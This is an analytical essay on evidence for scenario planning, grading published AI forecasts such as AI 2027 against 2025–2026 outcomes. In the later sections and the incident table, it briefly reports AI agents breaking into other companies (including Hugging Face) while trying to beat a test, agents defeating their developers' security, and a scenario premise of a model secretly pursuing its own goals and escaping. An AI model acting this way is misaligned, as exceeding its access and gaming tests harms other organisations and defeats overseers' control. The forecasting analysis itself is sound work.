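Overall, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The benefit of scenario training was modest, and it was largest in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. In the middle two weeks, the scores in the table were the same with scenario training as with no training. In the last week, scenario training was again associated with slightly better accuracy for people working alone, but with slightly worse accuracy for teams.

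This is the best evidence here that thinking in scenarios can improve judgement, since the researchers assigned the training at random and scored everyone against real events. But it doesn't show whether the improvement came from imagining more futures or from the warnings about probabilities, which Tetlock's experts lacked. Mellers and colleagues also dropped scenario training in the second year, when they repeated only the most effective approaches.

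The tournament questions were also short-term, open for about 102 days on average. They were only slightly different from a question about a 30-day halt within 12 months, but very different from one about who will control superintelligence.

### Confidence and decisions

Other researchers have studied planning exercises closer to those that companies run. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) found that working with scenarios could lead people to widen their ranges for uncertain quantities. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so this is probably an improvement, but confirming it requires comparing the ranges with the true values. If someone gives 90% ranges for 50 quantities, about 45 of the true values should fall inside them, and a planner who widens every range until it catches all 50 has become too cautious.

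In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found no general fall in confidence among practitioners who used scenarios when judging long-term investments in transport infrastructure. The practitioners came to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had considered and less if it did badly. This is a warning for policy exercises, because whoever writes the scenario can influence which investment people prefer. The practitioners also moved towards options that they could adapt later. Such options suit an uncertain future but usually cost more, so only later results could show whether they chose better.

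In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) reported an experiment in which scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. The participants were management students working on an exercise, so the researchers had to judge their decisions without seeing how they would have turned out in a real company.

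These studies make it plausible that scenarios change people's judgements and choices, but none tracked organisations for years to test whether those using scenarios made more money or avoided more disasters.

### Shell as evidence

Advocates often fill that gap with Shell's experience before the 1973 oil embargo. The case is mixed evidence that scenarios predict well, because Shell's scenarios got the timing of the disruption wrong and gave no probabilities. It is even weaker evidence that scenarios improve decisions, because by Wack's own estimate most of Shell's critical decision centres did not act on them. To credit the method, a historian would have to show that the centres that did act fared better than the rest of Shell, and that their managers or markets did not account for the difference.

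People also remember Shell because the story ended well. Suppose 100 large companies used a planning method with no value, and each had a 3% chance of a spectacular success that seemed to vindicate it. The chance of at least one such success would be about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A fair study would compare companies that wrote scenarios in the early 1970s, whatever happened to them later, with similar companies that did not.

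Even if Shell's planners deserve full credit, the scenarios may not explain their success. The planners' main insight was about the oil-producing countries' incentives, and an analyst could have explained it in an ordinary memo. The scenarios may have helped persuade managers to take the analysis seriously, which is useful but doesn't make a forecast more accurate. The case shows that a scenario team can spot a major change before it happens, but not how often teams do so.

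### A test on AI questions

None of the AI exercises described earlier compared people who used a scenario method with a randomly chosen group who did not. CSET's Foretell project also did not test whether its scenarios made the crowd more accurate. An experiment to test this would cost little more than an ordinary forecasting tournament.

Organisers could write 60 questions about events in the next 12 months, such as halts, incident disclosures and regulators' orders. They would randomly assign several hundred forecasters to four groups, all with the same background material and time. The first group would start from past frequencies and trends. The second would start by writing scenarios. The third would record an estimate for each whole outcome before writing scenarios, and the fourth would read the results of role-plays. If the second group did worse than the first and the third did not,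 the organisers would know that scenarios inflate probabilities on AI questions and that recording an estimate first prevents this.

To test role-play more directly, researchers could take real, unresolved disputes, such as a developer's negotiations with a regulator, and have ten groups act out each one. Somebody would have to list the possible decisions beforehand and include "none of these". This design would remove the main weakness of Green's experiments, and Green has called for more work on unresolved conflicts.

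The same tournament could compare the groups by the cost of their decisions as well as by their accuracy. In the earlier invented example, a regulator can train inspectors in advance for £1 million or hire outsiders after a halt for £5 million. Suppose participants face this choice for 50 developers, and ten of them later halt a model. Training for all 50 costs £50 million, as does training for none. Training only for the ten that halt costs £10 million. A participant who trains for 20 developers, including eight of the ten that halt, spends £20 million on training and £10 million on outsiders, or £30 million in all.

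The hardest problem would be finding enough separate events. After the break-in at Hugging Face, several developers changed their plans within weeks, and one incident of that size could settle a dozen of the 60 questions. A group that happened to expect it would look far more skilled than it was. The organisers would have to repeat the tournament over several years and treat questions that depend on the same event as a single case when comparing scores.

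## How published AI scenarios have fared

Nobody has run that experiment on AI questions, so the closest evidence comes from scenarios whose dates have begun to pass. Three are detailed enough to grade: Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), and *AI 2027*. Three cases are too few to show how well scenario writing works in general, but they show which kinds of claim have held up and how much the grades vary with who assigns them.

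### Turning a story into claims

A grader begins by listing every statement that has a date and a result outsiders could check. It is best to do this before looking up any results, because a grader who knows them may be tempted to skip a vague statement that turned out badly. Some predictions must be made more precise before they can be graded. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define the phrase precisely enough to test the prediction. Its author also wished Anthropic had made predictions for the intervening years, which would have shown whether the forecast was on course.

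The grader then chooses a scoring rule. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. Either rule is defensible if the grader chooses it in advance.

Graders can measure the error in a numerical forecast, but they have to judge whether a descriptive one came true, and they can disagree. AI 2027 depicts AIs functioning "more like employees" during 2025, and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate because coding agents had spread so quickly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts a similar prediction, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a miss.

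OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. A simple trend forecast, with revenue tripling in 2025, would have given $16.5 billion. AI 2027 predicted $18 billion, and the result was about $20 billion.

> skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ trend's error) = 1 − (2 ÷ 3.5) = 0.43

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means a forecast no better than the trend, and a negative score means a worse one. The score also depends on which trend is used. Compared with a forecast that revenue would only double, AI 2027 would score 0.78.

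### Why the percentage correct misleads

A forecaster who makes ten claims that are each 95% likely should get nine or ten right, so readers learn little from that result. Getting four right out of ten claims that were each 20% likely is more impressive, because the expected number is two.

AI 2027 contains both safe predictions and details that its authors thought unlikely. Its description of how developers write rules for a model's behaviour was already true on the day of publication, and the authors later called it an easy prediction. But Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goal that the scenario's AIs acquire. If that detail turns out to be wrong, a grader will learn almost nothing about the team's judgement, because the team expected it to be wrong.

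Claims can also depend on one another. Suppose ten claims all come true if coding agents become useful, which has a 50% chance, and all fail otherwise. The forecaster will score either 100% or 0%, but has in effect made only one prediction. AI 2027's claims about agents, revenue and company valuations overlap in this way. A fairer test would score the probabilities a forecaster gave to many separate events, but AI 2027 doesn't give probabilities for most of its details.

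### How the authors graded AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2026) grades quantitative predictions by how fast actual progress is relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. A simple way to calculate the pace is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a pace of 2.5 ÷ 13, or 0.19.

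The overall estimate was that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Grouping the predictions by subject and then combining the groups gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Combining the 15 individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread over four subjects, had a pace of 0.5, the mean of the 15 predictions would be 0.73, but the mean of the five subjects would be 0.60. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to group by subject because they are less uncertain about computing power than about the capabilities it will produce. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if they had chosen the method when they published the scenario.

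Errors in the original forecast also affected the grade. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had published by mistake.

The prediction for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up developers' software research, scored only 17%. A co-author explained in a reply to the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mainly because the team had changed its mind about the absolute level of uplift rather than its rate of growth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and the real figure at the end is 1.25. Measured from 1.2, the actual gain is 17% of the predicted gain. If researchers then find that uplift really started at 1.0, this rises to 83%.

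The team also used the pace to estimate when the takeoff would happen. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff runs through 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take about 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

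### Later grades

In August 2026, the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. Part of the change may come from grading a different set of predictions, because the team had dropped those about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. Removing the slow SWE-bench result would raise the average, while removing the on-schedule computing predictions would lower it.

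In AI 2027, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already exceeded that by the end of July 2026, when it passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August.

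The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, choosing which claims to count and how to weight them. But they published a spreadsheet of the 2025 results and reported misses, the largest of which was expecting far more public attention to AI than a survey found.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. About five months of predicted progress had therefore taken about six, a pace of roughly 83%, compared with the authors' own estimate of 65%. The reviewer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify, which may explain much of the difference.

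In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. If this is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Nine months earlier, the AI 2027 project had given itself its worst grade on a closely related measure.

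The evidence for this is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's own range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the estimate covers one company's scores on well-specified tests.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 had projected. Both findings could be true, because test scores can rise quickly while performance on messy work improves slowly. A grader should therefore report the two findings separately instead of averaging them into one pace.

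After publication, the team moved its forecasts later, then earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, the whole team expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of that at under 50% and reported that Kokotajlo had previously given such fast progress only about a 4% chance. One such surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, but it does show that the team had not simply been waiting for its original story to come true.

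### Races and incidents

The pace figures mostly concern technology and money. The table covers events that matter more for a race or an incident, graded as of the end of November 2026. The date for government involvement comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

| In AI 2027 | In reality | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US developer is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals. | The lead was 0–2 months in early 2026, by the authors' estimate. | The race was closer. |
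| The best Chinese models are about six months behind. | One capability index put the gap at about four months, which may be too low. | Roughly right |
| In mid-2026, China brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. | The authors saw no sign of this by August 2026. | Late, or not happening |
| By mid-2026, the leader's security can withstand criminal hackers and disgruntled staff. | The authors think OpenAI and Anthropic fall short, because their own agents can defeat their security. | Late |
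| In January 2027, a safety team finds that a model might survive on its own if it escaped. | By September 2026, four developers had disclosed break-ins by their models. | Harm came earlier, in another form. |
| In early 2027, the US government draws developers into its orbit. | Six firms signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. | Not due; a weak first step came early. |
| In February 2027, China steals the best American model. | The date has not arrived. | Not due |
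| In autumn 2027, a committee decides whether to stop using the best model. | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. | Caution came earlier, and companies chose it themselves. |

The errors are in different directions, so one correction can't fix them all. If the scenario's events ran at 75% of their original speed, the safety team's warning would arrive in about August 2027. But the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a forecaster who had applied the 75% figure to incidents would have expected the break-in more than a year too late.

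The incidents also had different causes. AI 2027's main danger is a model that secretly pursues its own long-term goals, whereas the agents at OpenAI were trying to beat a test. Their break-in makes the scenario's concern about control more credible, but it is not evidence for the later parts of the plot.

AI 2027 was probably too optimistic about smaller incidents. It predicted that by late 2025, models on sale would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users had prompted them. The AI Futures Project lists Grok's 2025 outburst, in which it called itself "MechaHitler", as a possible counterexample. Users had prompted some of this behaviour, so it may not count.

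### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, argues on Astral Codex Ten that it reads like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed, but he also lists errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to match people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. A predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen, and Second Thoughts quotes one of AI 2027's authors acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared".

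The 2021 scenario placed a government's move in the race too late and a harm too early. AI 2027 made the opposite errors, placing action by China's government too early and a harm too late. The two scenarios share a lead author, but they don't show a consistent bias that a reader could correct for.

In his essay, Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used to train the best models and the efficiency of their algorithms each to grow about threefold a year. Nathan Delisle checked the calculations a year later and found rough support for this pace, although individual models differed from the trend by up to a factor of three. Investment in data centres has grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

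His prediction that freely downloadable models would fade has fared much worse. By mid-2026, the best Chinese ones were only a few months behind the leading American models. The very best models are still private, so the prediction holds if he meant only that. But the essay's policy advice depends on the stronger claim, because restricting access to American models gives the country a lasting advantage only if rivals can't soon build or copy something similar.

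Two other predictions are still open. One is that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and the other is that the US government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's evidence of faster research favours the first. The voluntary accord is only weak evidence for the second, since it leaves companies in charge. It would help to decide now what would settle each prediction. For example, a project could count as a government project only if it has an official budget and the government controls training.

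### How forecasting surveys compare

The AI Digest, an online publication, asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the respondents were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
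| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted results on two benchmarks well but were much less accurate about real-world effects. In these one-year forecasts, those who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

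The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. On the scale from 0 to 2 that Mellers and colleagues used, where lower is better, these forecasts score 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to measure skill, but these results give no evidence that the crowd was skilled at forecasting risk.

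AI 2027 forecast revenue more accurately than the survey. Its figure for OpenAI was 10% too low, while the survey's median for the three companies combined was 47% too low. AI 2027 had a slight advantage because it was published in April 2025, whereas the survey gave forecasters OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The survey was more accurate on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, for which it asked for exact scores. Both overestimated SWE-bench results and public concern.

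Scenarios can also include events that nobody thought to ask about. *What 2026 Looks Like* included restrictions on chip exports, and AI 2027 described developers using their own models to speed up research. The survey covered incidents only indirectly, through OpenAI's risk ratings, so even perfectly accurate forecasts would not have warned readers that an AI agent might break into another company during a test. However, AI 2027 did not give readers probabilities for judging how seriously to take each event.

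Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that his own forecasts had been too slow as well.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion for that year. Its questions about December can't be graded until the year is over.

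### Which scenarios people remember

*What 2026 Looks Like* is famous partly because its predictions turned out well. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the year after it was published, and *AI 2027* cites his earlier successes as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. As with Shell, the method looks better than it is because people tend to remember the scenarios that succeeded.

Choosing the boldest claims has the opposite effect. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. Extreme claims attract the most attention, so this 20% rate can't be taken as the rate for AI forecasts in general.

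A fairer sample would include every dated AI scenario published in a particular year on a few chosen websites, graded by people who hadn't written any of them.

### When a scenario changes what it predicts

Publishing a scenario can make its events more or less likely. If officials read that China will steal a model in February 2027 and developers then tighten their security, the theft may never happen. A grader would mark the prediction wrong even though it had been useful. Conversely, a scenario that describes a race as unavoidable could help cause one by persuading governments to join.

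Sarma and colleagues use Moore's Law as an example of a self-fulfilling forecast. It began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, but the chip industry turned it into a shared plan, and companies worked to keep up with the predicted pace. AI forecasts could similarly attract money and talent, or prompt regulation.

AI 2027 reached officials. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reported that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview when discussing the AI race with China. Kokotajlo also testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. His testimony shows that he had an audience, but not that anyone changed a decision because of it.

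Evidence that scenarios have influenced developers is even weaker. OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed failures in its own systems, and those failures are enough to explain the pauses. Establishing an effect would require something like an internal memo that cited AI 2027 before a decision, or a group of officials who changed a plan after reading it while similar officials who hadn't read it kept theirs.

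### What nobody has been able to grade

The biggest claims in these scenarios concern AGI and what follows it. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so no forecast of its arrival has been resolved. Good results on short-term benchmark questions may not carry over to forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

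Their review also found little independent checking. A single person or team usually produces an influential model, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Forecasters and AI companies share social circles, so they may make the same mistakes. The review also has links to that community, since Kokotajlo gave feedback on it, but its criticism applies directly to his project.

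Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as more reliable signals than specific dates for AGI. The records of AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* are consistent with this so far, because both predicted computing power or spending well and government actions less well.

Future forecasts may be harder to grade. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer by separating a question about technology from one about politics. But if researchers are still in charge at the end of 2027 after several developers have paused, the team can say that its condition was not met. To keep such a forecast testable, the team would have to specify in advance how much delay counts as a slowdown and give a second probability that allows for slowdowns.
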